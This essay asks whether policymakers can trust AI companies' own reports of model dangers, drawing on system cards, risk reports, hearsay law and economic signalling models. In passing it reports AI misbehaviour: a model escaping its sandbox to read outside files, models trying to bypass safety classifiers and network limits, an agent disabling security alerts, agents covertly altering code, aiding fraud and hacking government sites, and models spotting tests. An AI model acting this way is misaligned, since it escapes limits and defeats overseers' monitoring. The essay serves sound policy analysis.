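# Can policymakers trust what AI companies report about the dangers of their own models?

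## What AI companies publish about the dangers of their own models

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Several of them publish accounts of the harm their models could do. These accounts cover dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. Much of what governments know about either subject comes from the developers, and officials disagree about the value of these accounts. Some dismiss them as marketing or as a bid for favourable rules. Others give them extra weight because a company seems to have little reason to publish bad news about its own product.

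Governments depend on developers because developers have earlier and fuller access to their models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company tests successive "snapshots" of a model during training and holds a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes similar monitoring at OpenAI, both during training and while its researchers use the models for their own work. Some models never reach the public. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one, known as Model 2, that it does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

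Outside testers sometimes provide evidence about a model's dangers, but they get less access than its developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran cyber tests on Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of that model itself.

### Four kinds of document

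The most familiar publication is the system card, which a developer releases with a model to report its tests of the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Company staff write it, sometimes with summaries from outside testers. Anthropic's cards also bear on its compliance with disclosure laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The cards vary a good deal in depth. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. OpenAI's are thinner, and in *GPT 5.5* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called one of them "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

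A system card gives scores and some description of how the company obtained them, but not the underlying records. In the Opus 5 card, for example, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had caught the model trying to bypass safety classifiers (programs that screen what a model reads and writes) or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Readers cannot recount those outputs or find out what the monitoring missed.

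A periodic risk report covers a company's models together. Anthropic publishes such reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for catastrophic risks. In each one, it explains how its models' capabilities, the threats it considers and its safeguards fit together. In a system card issued between two reports, it states whether the new model changes that analysis. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial version, published in October as practice for obligations the company might later take on. Full reports followed in February and August 2026. The August report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

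Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to act against their developer unnoticed. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour without the company knowing. In a list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise more often that they are being tested, than it believes.

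Anthropic redacts parts of the public versions of its reports. In its report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it said it removed text that might help someone misuse a model, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. An internal "Stress-Testing Team" could read the redacted text. Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does, on the company's terms. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

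Research posts follow no such schedule. A company's researchers write them, often with outside co-authors, about a behaviour they have studied. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, a team of five that includes one researcher from the UK AI Security Institute, describe four failures of frontier models working as agents, which carry out tasks using tools with little supervision. In the simulations, some agents covertly changed code, and some helped users commit fraud. A post of this kind can establish that a model will behave a certain way in a scenario designed to elicit that behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, for which the developer holds the records.

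An incident report describes something that went wrong in training, testing or use. OpenAI publishes cases under its misalignment reporting framework. In one, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. Companies also report incidents in other documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox (a closed-off test environment) and read files outside it. An outside partner noticed this during testing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. The public sees only the cases that somebody noticed and the company chose to publish, and OpenAI concedes that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

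### One system card: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card on September 22, 2026. The summary at the front of the *System Card* (2026) begins with the catastrophic risks that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known kinds of weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It meets the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the Opus 5 card, the company acknowledged that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and explained that it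 assumes so as a precaution. For CB-2, it relied largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, reasoning that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it.

Anthropic also assessed whether its models have begun to speed up the development of later models. It found Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and its own measurements showed no sign that AI was causing a lasting doubling of the speed of its work. The company said external testing supported these findings. METR said its contribution on this point was limited: it tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR did not set out to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds.

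Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the 2025 pilot report, the report on Mythos Preview and the Opus 5 card of July 2026. Anthropic raised the rating in August, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. The Opus 5.5 card carries the August rating forward, so the rating reflects the company's models and safeguards taken together more than Opus 5.5's own test results. METR's summary did not assess Opus 5.5's alignment.

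The same summary includes less favourable results a page later. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. In long conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on requests about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations, but better on biological weapons. However, Anthropic saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and it found no critical-severity jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards). In another test, Opus 5.5 tried to cross containment boundaries about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

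### Findings, warnings and admissions

All of these are risk findings, meaning specific published results about a danger of a specific model. A chief executive's warning about AI in general is not a risk finding, although the two often appear together. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes the model as the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier", and links to an essay on that theme by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei argues that AI development should be slow enough for safety practices to stay ahead of it. On the same page, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 and achieved the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests models across thousands of simulated scenarios.

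No test of Opus 5.5 could settle whether Amodei is right about the pace of the industry, but someone with the model and the scenarios could check the audit score by running the audit again. So an official can't judge the score by whether the essay seems self-serving or convincing.

Some findings are admissions, which appear to damage the developer that publishes them. Others are reassuring, because they report that a danger is absent, low or contained by safeguards. In the Opus 5.5 card, the poor record on malicious requests is an admission and the CB-2 verdict is reassuring, but many results are harder to classify. The statement that a model may have reached CB-1 means that it could help an amateur with a weapon, but also that it is very capable, and Anthropic pairs the statement with a description of its biological safeguards. In the agent tests, the model that refused the fewest malicious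 requests also gave the most help with benign and dual-use security work, and a firm that buys AI for its security team might count that help in the model's favour.

Admissions about a company's own conduct are the hardest to read as advertising. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on some 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web judged this the most serious disclosure in the report, though most coverage had led with the change in the misalignment rating. A summary by thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses Anthropic disclosed, including a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and agents that worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic concludes in the same report that the risk from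 misalignment is low, so anyone who calls such a report candid or self-serving needs to specify which finding they mean.

### Four things "trust" can mean

Trusting one of these documents may only mean believing a result. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tried to cross its limits about 85% less often than two earlier models. A reader who believes this result accepts that the company ran the test competently and reported the result honestly.

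Believing that the report is complete takes more trust than believing its figures, because a company can publish only accurate figures and still withhold a worse one. Readers can at least see where a report has been redacted, but nothing in it shows whether the developer skipped a test or ran one without mentioning it, even if the account of the containment test is honest.

Companies also interpret their results, and even a sound measurement can mislead. OpenAI calls its evaluations proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. In its own research, models that were especially prone to reasoning about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might have expected them to behave better when tested. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores had some value for comparing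 models, but they did not accurately measure how often a model would misbehave.

Interpreting results also includes choosing a threshold and deciding that a model falls short of it. Anthropic does both, and it revised its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons between its February and August reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's November 2026 review of the card for a newer Anthropic model, relies on the company's data throughout. It accepts the company's verdict on CB-2 and tentatively accepts its rating of "low" for misalignment, but rejects its verdict on AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, which thezvi considered reasonably close in capability. He also complained that the company had not made clear what result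 would have triggered the higher biological threshold.

Finally, a reader may be asked to accept a policy decision. Anthropic concluded that it could release Opus 5.5 with most cybersecurity tasks rerouted to an older model and with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Someone could believe every result and the rating of "low" and still think that a low risk of catastrophe is too much for a private company to accept on everyone's behalf. A biologist whose legitimate work the safeguards block might think they are too strict. The risk reports also cover more than individual releases. The February 2026 report includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, followed by a determination that weighs risk against benefit. An official can believe what Anthropic reports about the contractor chats without accepting that determination.

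## Why an admission against one's own interest can count as strong evidence

Buyers tend to believe a seller who points out a fault in the goods. The seller loses money by mentioning it, so the fault is probably real. People who give extra weight to AI companies' admissions reason the same way. For example, Anthropic had no obvious reason to make up its disclosure about the unfiltered contractor chats.

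The argument has four premises:

1. Publishing the finding hurts the company.
2. The company knows this.
3. The company gains nothing that makes up for the harm.
4. The company could have kept quiet.

If all four premises are true, the company had a reason to stay silent and no selfish reason to speak, so the best remaining explanation for its admission is that it believes the finding. If a premise is false, the effect on this inference depends on which one it is.

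If publishing a finding does not harm the company, the finding deserves the same credit as the company's other statements. Harm can be difficult to judge because the same statement reaches several audiences. For example, Anthropic's statement that a model may have reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds will alarm a health ministry but may please an investor.

An admission that harms a company is stronger evidence only if the company foresaw the harm, because unforeseen harm could not have deterred it from making the admission. For example, when Gregory Lozado was on trial in the US for possessing ammunition as a felon, he wanted the jury to hear that his brother-in-law, Novelle Farris, had claimed the ammunition as his own. The trial judge excluded the claim, and an appeals court, the Tenth Circuit (2015), agreed. According to a summary on the legal research site Midpage, the judges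 thought Farris probably did not know that it is a federal crime for a drug user to possess ammunition. He could have made the claim without thinking he was risking anything. A research team that publishes a result without expecting regulators to notice it is in a similar position. Any trouble the result later causes is not evidence that it is accurate, though it may be.

The premise about gains is the most contested. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, a report by the Associated Press, Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook suggests that AI companies call for caution to please investors before they sell shares to the public. If a company gains more from a warning than it loses, it has reason to issue the warning whether or not it is true, or to choose the most frightening interpretation of an ambiguous test. But Rolfes was discussing general calls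 for caution, and his explanation fits a speech about superhuman machines better than an admission that a filter failed to run for most of a year.

Sometimes a company can't realistically keep a finding quiet, because a law may require disclosure or outsiders may already know. The Los Angeles Times credits Transluce, an evaluation lab, with revealing that OpenAI agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. Once an outsider has revealed an incident like that, the company's own account shows little more than that denial had become impractical. A disclosure required by law can still be reliable, but its reliability comes from the penalty for lying rather than from the company's willingness to speak.

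Even when all four premises hold, they show only that the company believes its finding. A bug in the software that scores a test can produce an alarming result that everyone at the company believes.

### The rule in court

American courts apply the same reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. In the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* makes an exception for a statement against interest, which a reasonable person "would have made only if the person believed it to be true" because it was so contrary to their financial interests or so likely to expose them to a lawsuit or prosecution. A statement that costs a company sales could in principle qualify.

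The hearsay exception for statements against interest applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify. It allows jurors to hear the statement, but they remain free to disbelieve it. In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution must also be supported by circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy. Under an amendment that took effect in December 2024, judges deciding whether it meets that requirement must consider the circumstances in which the speaker made it and any independent evidence for or against it. A policymaker who wants outside evidence before acting on a company's admission is applying a similar standard.

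Many statements mix confession with other claims, and the leading case on them is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A deputy sheriff stopped a car driven by Reginald Harris and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk. Harris told a federal drug agent he was transporting the cocaine for Fredel Williamson and was supposed to leave it in a dumpster. When the agent began to arrange a supervised delivery, Harris admitted he had made up the dumpster story, and said Williamson had been driving ahead of him and had seen the police search. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the judge let the agent testify to what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

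Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, held that the exception covers only remarks that individually incriminate the speaker. In her view, Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine would qualify, because it gave up his only possible defence. His remarks about Williamson did little to incriminate Harris himself and might have earned him a shorter sentence. Being part of the same confession did not make them more credible. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," O'Connor wrote, and she noted that parts of Harris's first account had turned out to be false. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to examine the confession remark by remark.

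The justices disagreed about how far to take this. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded everything Harris said, because the police had caught him with the drugs, so a denial had little chance of success, and his confession made Williamson look like the main culprit. Justice Anthony Kennedy and two others favoured a broader reading that would also admit neutral remarks accompanying a confession.

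Applying O'Connor's rule to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 means judging each claim separately. The reports of the model's poor record on malicious requests and its decline from Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations count against the company, so they deserve extra credence. The conclusion that the model falls short of the higher biological threshold and the report that nobody found a critical-severity jailbreak both favour the company. They may well be right, but the admissions elsewhere in the card don't make them more credible.

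Some claims are part admission and part reassurance. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", the increase reflected badly on the company, so readers can credit it as an admission. The claim that the risk is no higher than "low" is a reassurance, and it needs separate support.

Under Ginsburg's stricter view, Anthropic's report of the Mythos 5.1 sandbox escape would deserve no special credit, because an outside partner already knew about the escape and the company described it as minor. But the partner might never have gone public, in which case Anthropic did have a choice about whether to disclose it.

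Unlike a trial judge, who must either admit a remark or exclude it, a policymaker can read the favourable parts of a system card and give them as much weight as the described tests deserve.

### How far an admission should change a reader's mind

The strength of a report as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not. In an example with invented numbers, before a developer publishes anything about its new model, an official thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the model has some dangerous capability, or odds of 1 to 4.

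If admitting a danger is against the developer's interest, the developer might report a real danger half the time and a nonexistent one only 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 divided by 0.02, or 25. Multiplying the official's initial odds of 1 to 4 by 25 gives 25 to 4, so a report should raise the official's probability of danger from 0.2 to about 0.86.

If alarming reports also help sales, the developer might report a real danger 90% of the time and a non-existent one 45% of the time. It could reach the second figure without fabricating anything, by publicising every ambiguous result. The likelihood ratio is now 2, so the odds become 2 to 4, a probability of about 0.33. The official has read the same words in both cases, but in the second should still think the danger is probably absent.

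A developer's silence is also evidence. When admitting a danger would hurt the developer, it says nothing about half of all real dangers and about 98% of non-existent ones, so silence lowers the official's estimate of the probability that a danger is real from 0.2 to about 0.11. When alarming reports help sales, the developer would rarely stay silent about a real danger, so silence lowers the estimate from 0.2 to about 0.04.

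An official who dismisses alarming reports because companies profit from them should, by the same reasoning, be very reassured when a company reports nothing alarming. Few sceptics seem likely to welcome that conclusion. Someone who thinks that admissions hurt the company must also accept an awkward conclusion, which is that on these numbers companies never report half of the real dangers.

In practice, an official will not be sure which description fits a given company. The official can account for this uncertainty by averaging the two sets of probabilities, as in the middle rows of this table.

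| What the official believes about the developer | Chance of a report if the danger is real | Chance of a report if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a report | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions are costly | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 10% chance that alarm sells | 0.54 | 0.063 | 8.6 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 50% chance that alarm sells | 0.70 | 0.235 | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
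| Alarm sells | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

An admission is strong evidence mainly because false admissions are rare, and even a modest chance that companies have a motive to raise false alarms makes false admissions much more common. If the official allows just a 10% chance that alarming reports help sales, the likelihood ratio drops from 25 to under 9. At a 50% chance it is about 3, much closer to the sceptic's figure than to the believer's.

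For the same reason, the ratio should vary between findings from the same company. An impressive cyberattack by a model could attract customers as well as worry them, so the official might use a figure near the bottom of the table. A failure to run a safety filter has much less obvious appeal, so a figure near the top seems more reasonable.

### What economists' models of communication add

These probabilities are arbitrary. The actual probabilities for a company depend on its incentives, and economists have worked out how incentives affect what a listener can learn from a speaker.

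The least promising case is cheap talk, meaning a message that is free to send and that the receiver cannot verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who must act on the message. In its best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the receiver's action and that side's ideal action. The receiver's ideal equals the truth, while the sender's differs from it by a fixed amount, the bias, which both sides know.

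In the example, a company wants to play danger down. The true danger is a number from 0 to 1, an official chooses how strictly to respond, and the company prefers a response 0.1 below the one the danger warrants. The company cannot credibly report the exact level. If the official believed its figure, it would report one 0.1 too low, and an official who knew this would add 0.1 back. But the company can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 0.7. The official then responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the company would like a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers the milder response at any lower level of danger and the stricter one at any higher level, so it has no reason to lie.

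For a company with this kind of bias, the dividing line is at one half plus twice the bias. A bias of 0.2 puts the line at 0.9, so the company warns the official only in the most dangerous tenth of cases. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the line reaches 1, so no cases fall above it and the official learns nothing from what the company says.

In the example with a bias of 0.1, the alarming message is also the more precise one. "Above 0.7" narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, while "below 0.7" leaves a range of 0.7. This formalises the intuition that a statement against one's own interest is worth more than a statement in its favour. The result depends on the official knowing which way the company leans. If the company wanted a stricter response than the danger warranted, perhaps because strict rules would hold back its rivals, the line would move to 0.3 and the alarming message would become the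 vague one. An official therefore has to decide which way the company is biased before using the model to interpret an admission, and believers and sceptics disagree about the direction of that bias.

Costs can make a message credible when talk alone could not. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how. Some workers produce 1 unit of value and others 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful in this model, but each unit of it costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, getting that education costs a less productive worker 1.5, which is more than the extra 1 in pay, but costs a more productive worker only 0.75. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers can infer productivity from it.

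The expense matters in Spence's model because it differs between the two kinds of worker. The simple version of the argument about admissions lacks this difference, since a developer that loses a contract by calling its model dangerous loses it whether or not the statement is true. For the admission to be strong evidence, something else has to make a false one worse for the company than a true one. Outsiders might test the model, fail to find the danger and embarrass the company. Hiding a real danger may also be risky, because an accident could reveal it and lead to lawsuits. Where neither is likely, an expensive admission can still be weak evidence.

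Spence's workers also profit from their signal, since they get an education to earn a higher wage. Similarly, a company may publish embarrassing findings to gain a reputation for honesty. Those findings can still be informative if outsiders would catch a false one, so the argument doesn't need the premise that the company has no offsetting gain. But a company that has earned such a reputation can use it to make its reassurances more persuasive, and O'Connor refused to credit statements of that kind merely because they accompanied admissions.

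### When silence is bad news

Silence was mildly reassuring in the numerical example. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, reach the opposite conclusion. In their models, a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it or withhold the proof, but cannot forge it.

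Suppose five developers have models with danger levels from 1 to 5, and each can prove its model's level. If all of them kept quiet, the public would assume the average, 3, so the developers at levels 1 and 2 would do better by publishing. The average among the silent developers would then be 4, so the developer at level 3 would publish too. That would raise the average to 4.5, and the developer at level 4 would also publish. Only the developer of the most dangerous model would still be silent, and the public could infer from its silence that its model is at level 5.

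The two results conflict because they assume different things about safe companies. In the numerical example, a company with a safe model had nothing to publish, so a reader should expect it to stay silent. Grossman and Milgrom assume that a safe company would prove its safety. Whether a developer's silence should worry an official therefore depends on whether developers can prove that their models are safe. A developer can show fairly convincingly that a model fails a particular set of chemistry questions. Proving that a model has no hidden ability to act against its developer is much harder, and Anthropic lists its uncertainty about this among the limitations of its risk report.

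The chain of inference also breaks if the public does not know whether the company has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye (1985) analysed this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. A silent developer might be hiding a bad result or might have no result at all. If a model's danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is an even chance that its developer never ran the relevant test, readers who know only these odds should assume a danger of about 0.59 when they hear nothing. A developer whose test shows less than that will publish, and one whose test shows more will keep quiet. About 41% of the developers that ran the test, those with the most dangerous models, can therefore conceal their results. If readers knew that every developer had run the test, none could hide a bad result in this way. A rule that made developers announce each test before running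 it would therefore make their later silence more informative, even without forcing them to publish the results.

The remaining model, from Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), shows that a decision maker may do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one. The invented numbers from earlier illustrate this. An official initially puts the probability of danger at 0.2 and will restrict an AI model only if that probability exceeds 0.5. A warning from a neutral adviser who is right 70% of the time raises it only to about 0.37, so the official won't restrict the model whatever this adviser says. A reluctant adviser who warns at the costly-admission rates misses half of the real dangers, but a warning from this adviser raises the probability to 0.86, enough for the official to restrict the model.

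Calvert's result gives policymakers a reason to keep listening to developers, even when developers would prefer to reassure them. But it does not justify relying on developers alone, because the reluctant adviser says nothing about half of the real dangers.

### How audiences react to speakers who argue against their interest

Psychologists have tested whether people give more credit to speakers who argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had participants read arguments for giving the courts either more power or less, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger courts.

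Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) looked at why this happens. Wood (1978) describes the experiment in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main industry could either overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk permanently polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers varied whether his past ties were to industry or to environmental groups, and whether his audience consisted of company workers or of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

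The speech was less persuasive when it matched what participants expected from the speaker's background or his audience. A lawyer with an environmentalist past seemed sincere but likely to have a slanted view of the facts, which the researchers called knowledge bias. A lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear seemed insincere, which they called reporting bias.

When an AI company admits something against its own interest, the admission is good evidence against reporting bias, because a company that was shading its findings to please customers would have shaded this one in the other direction. But the admission is no evidence against knowledge bias. Researchers who joined the company because they fear the technology may see a threat in an ambiguous test and report it honestly. Officials who suspect this need to examine how the researchers ran the test, since further proof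 of their sincerity would not help.

The evidence for the effect is fairly consistent. Wood lists nine studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally came across as more honest or impartial and were more persuasive. She also cites two, from 1968 and 1975, in which the predicted effects did not always appear. In the 1968 study, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as one they had no expectations about. Wood suspected that some experiments had not properly established the expectation, since few measured it.

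Later evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. *Media Bias and Influence*, by Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight (2011), examines newspaper endorsements in US presidential elections. An endorsement of the Democratic candidate influenced voters less when it came from a left-leaning newspaper than from a neutral or right-leaning one, and the same pattern held for Republican candidates and right-leaning newspapers.

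In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value hypothetical used cars using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral parties. The sources also differed in how much they knew about cars. A source's bias affected people's judgments more when the source was more expert. If officials behave the same way, their views about an AI company's motives will matter a great deal, because few sources know more about a model than its developer.

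Wood also expected the effect to have a limit. She predicted that when a message is very far from the listener's own opinion, the listener will look for an explanation for it other than the facts, even if the speaker had strong reasons to say the opposite. An official who regards talk of catastrophic risk as a hoax might respond to a damaging admission by looking harder for the company's ulterior motive.

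None of these studies shows that people who trust reluctant speakers end up with more accurate beliefs. In the laboratory experiments, the researchers wrote the messages and measured persuasion. If audiences reward speakers for seeming impartial, speakers have a reason to fake it. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes paid reviewers who insert typing errors so that readers will take them for ordinary customers. A company could likewise include a few harmless admissions in a system card to make the rest more believable.

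### Employees who gave up money to speak

Employees write a company's documents, and their interests may differ from the company's. A researcher can build a career on a striking discovery that costs the employer sales, while another may own shares that would lose value if the same discovery became public. To judge whether an admission went against the speaker's interest, a reader therefore has to ask who decided to publish it and what that person stood to lose.

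Employees who resign and speak out are a clearer case, because it is easier to see what they lose. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Employees must stay six months before they own any of their equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios. In his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt".

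Besides the interest he had given up, Coxon's warning presumably also went against one he had kept, his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. OpenAI might benefit from trouble at Anthropic alone, but Coxon called for a pause in AI development, which would hurt OpenAI too.

Daniel Kokotajlo appeared to give up more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He declined to sign an exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity he was forgoing made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. He still could not speak entirely freely, because he was bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

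OpenAI later told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo's decision still has value as evidence. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement against interest is assessed by how much the speaker stood to lose when making it, and Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when he refused to sign.

The episode also affects how to interpret employees' silence. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents bore the signatures of senior executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, who had apologised for the terms and said he had not known about them. An employee who had signed such an agreement would have kept quiet whether or not they had seen something dangerous, so outsiders should have learned little from their silence.

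Coxon and Kokotajlo's sacrifices are strong evidence that they are sincere, which counts against the theory that fear of AI among company staff is an act for investors. The sacrifices are weaker evidence that the fear is justified. A company that attracts people who worry about AI will probably see a few such resignations even if its models are safe, so the probability of one occurring without any real danger may be far above 2%. Resigning can also bring rewards other than money. Coxon's post has had more than 115 million views, and Kokotajlo now leads an advocacy organisation. Kokotajlo also told the Associated Press that he had advised Coxon before the resignation, so the two cases are not fully independent.

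A speaker's knowledge of the subject matters as much as how far the statement harms the speaker's interests. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Fortune (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His remark about the missing plan comes much closer than his forecast to the kind of statement that O'Connor would have admitted as evidence, because it concerns his own field at his own company and embarrasses his employer. The forecast is an opinion about the future on which informed people differ widely.

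Coxon, who had just resigned to warn the public, told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His story would have been more dramatic if he had seen such compromises. His remark favours Anthropic but weakened his own case, which makes it better evidence than the same remark from an Anthropic spokesperson. It covers only what he could observe in four months.

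## Does reporting danger help or hurt the company?

The argument from admissions depends on publication hurting the company, but many critics think a risk finding helps it by working as an advertisement. They reason that a model can only be dangerous if it is powerful, and that powerful models attract customers, engineers and investors. A company that reports that its model can break into secure networks has told all of these people how good the model is. They may even believe the report more readily than an advertisement, because it sounds like an admission.

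Even if companies report dangers as a form of marketing, their findings could still be accurate. But the reports wouldn't deserve the extra trust readers would give to an admission that hurts the company making it.

Warnings of danger don't appeal to everyone a company needs, though the charge assumes they do. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, portraying AI as dangerous helps companies raise money, because it suggests that only a few can build it safely, but it frightens consumers. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters that Axios cites, only 26% viewed AI positively. Several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI. A warning may therefore help or hurt a company overall depending on whether it needs investors or voters more at the time.

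### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

The charge goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published a research paper and a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, which it withheld along with the training data and training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

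Some researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused the company on Twitter of hyping its work and spreading fear while making the results harder to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his response *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something that might be too dangerous to release, and the coverage brought it far more attention than a text generator would normally have received.

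OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November 2019. By then, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also described research at Cornell University in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version, which was already public.

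Critics can fairly cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, but the lack of known misuse is weaker evidence than it looks, because machine-written text was hard to spot online and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The abuse OpenAI had described later occurred with better models. In May 2024, the company reported disrupting five covert influence operations that were using its products.

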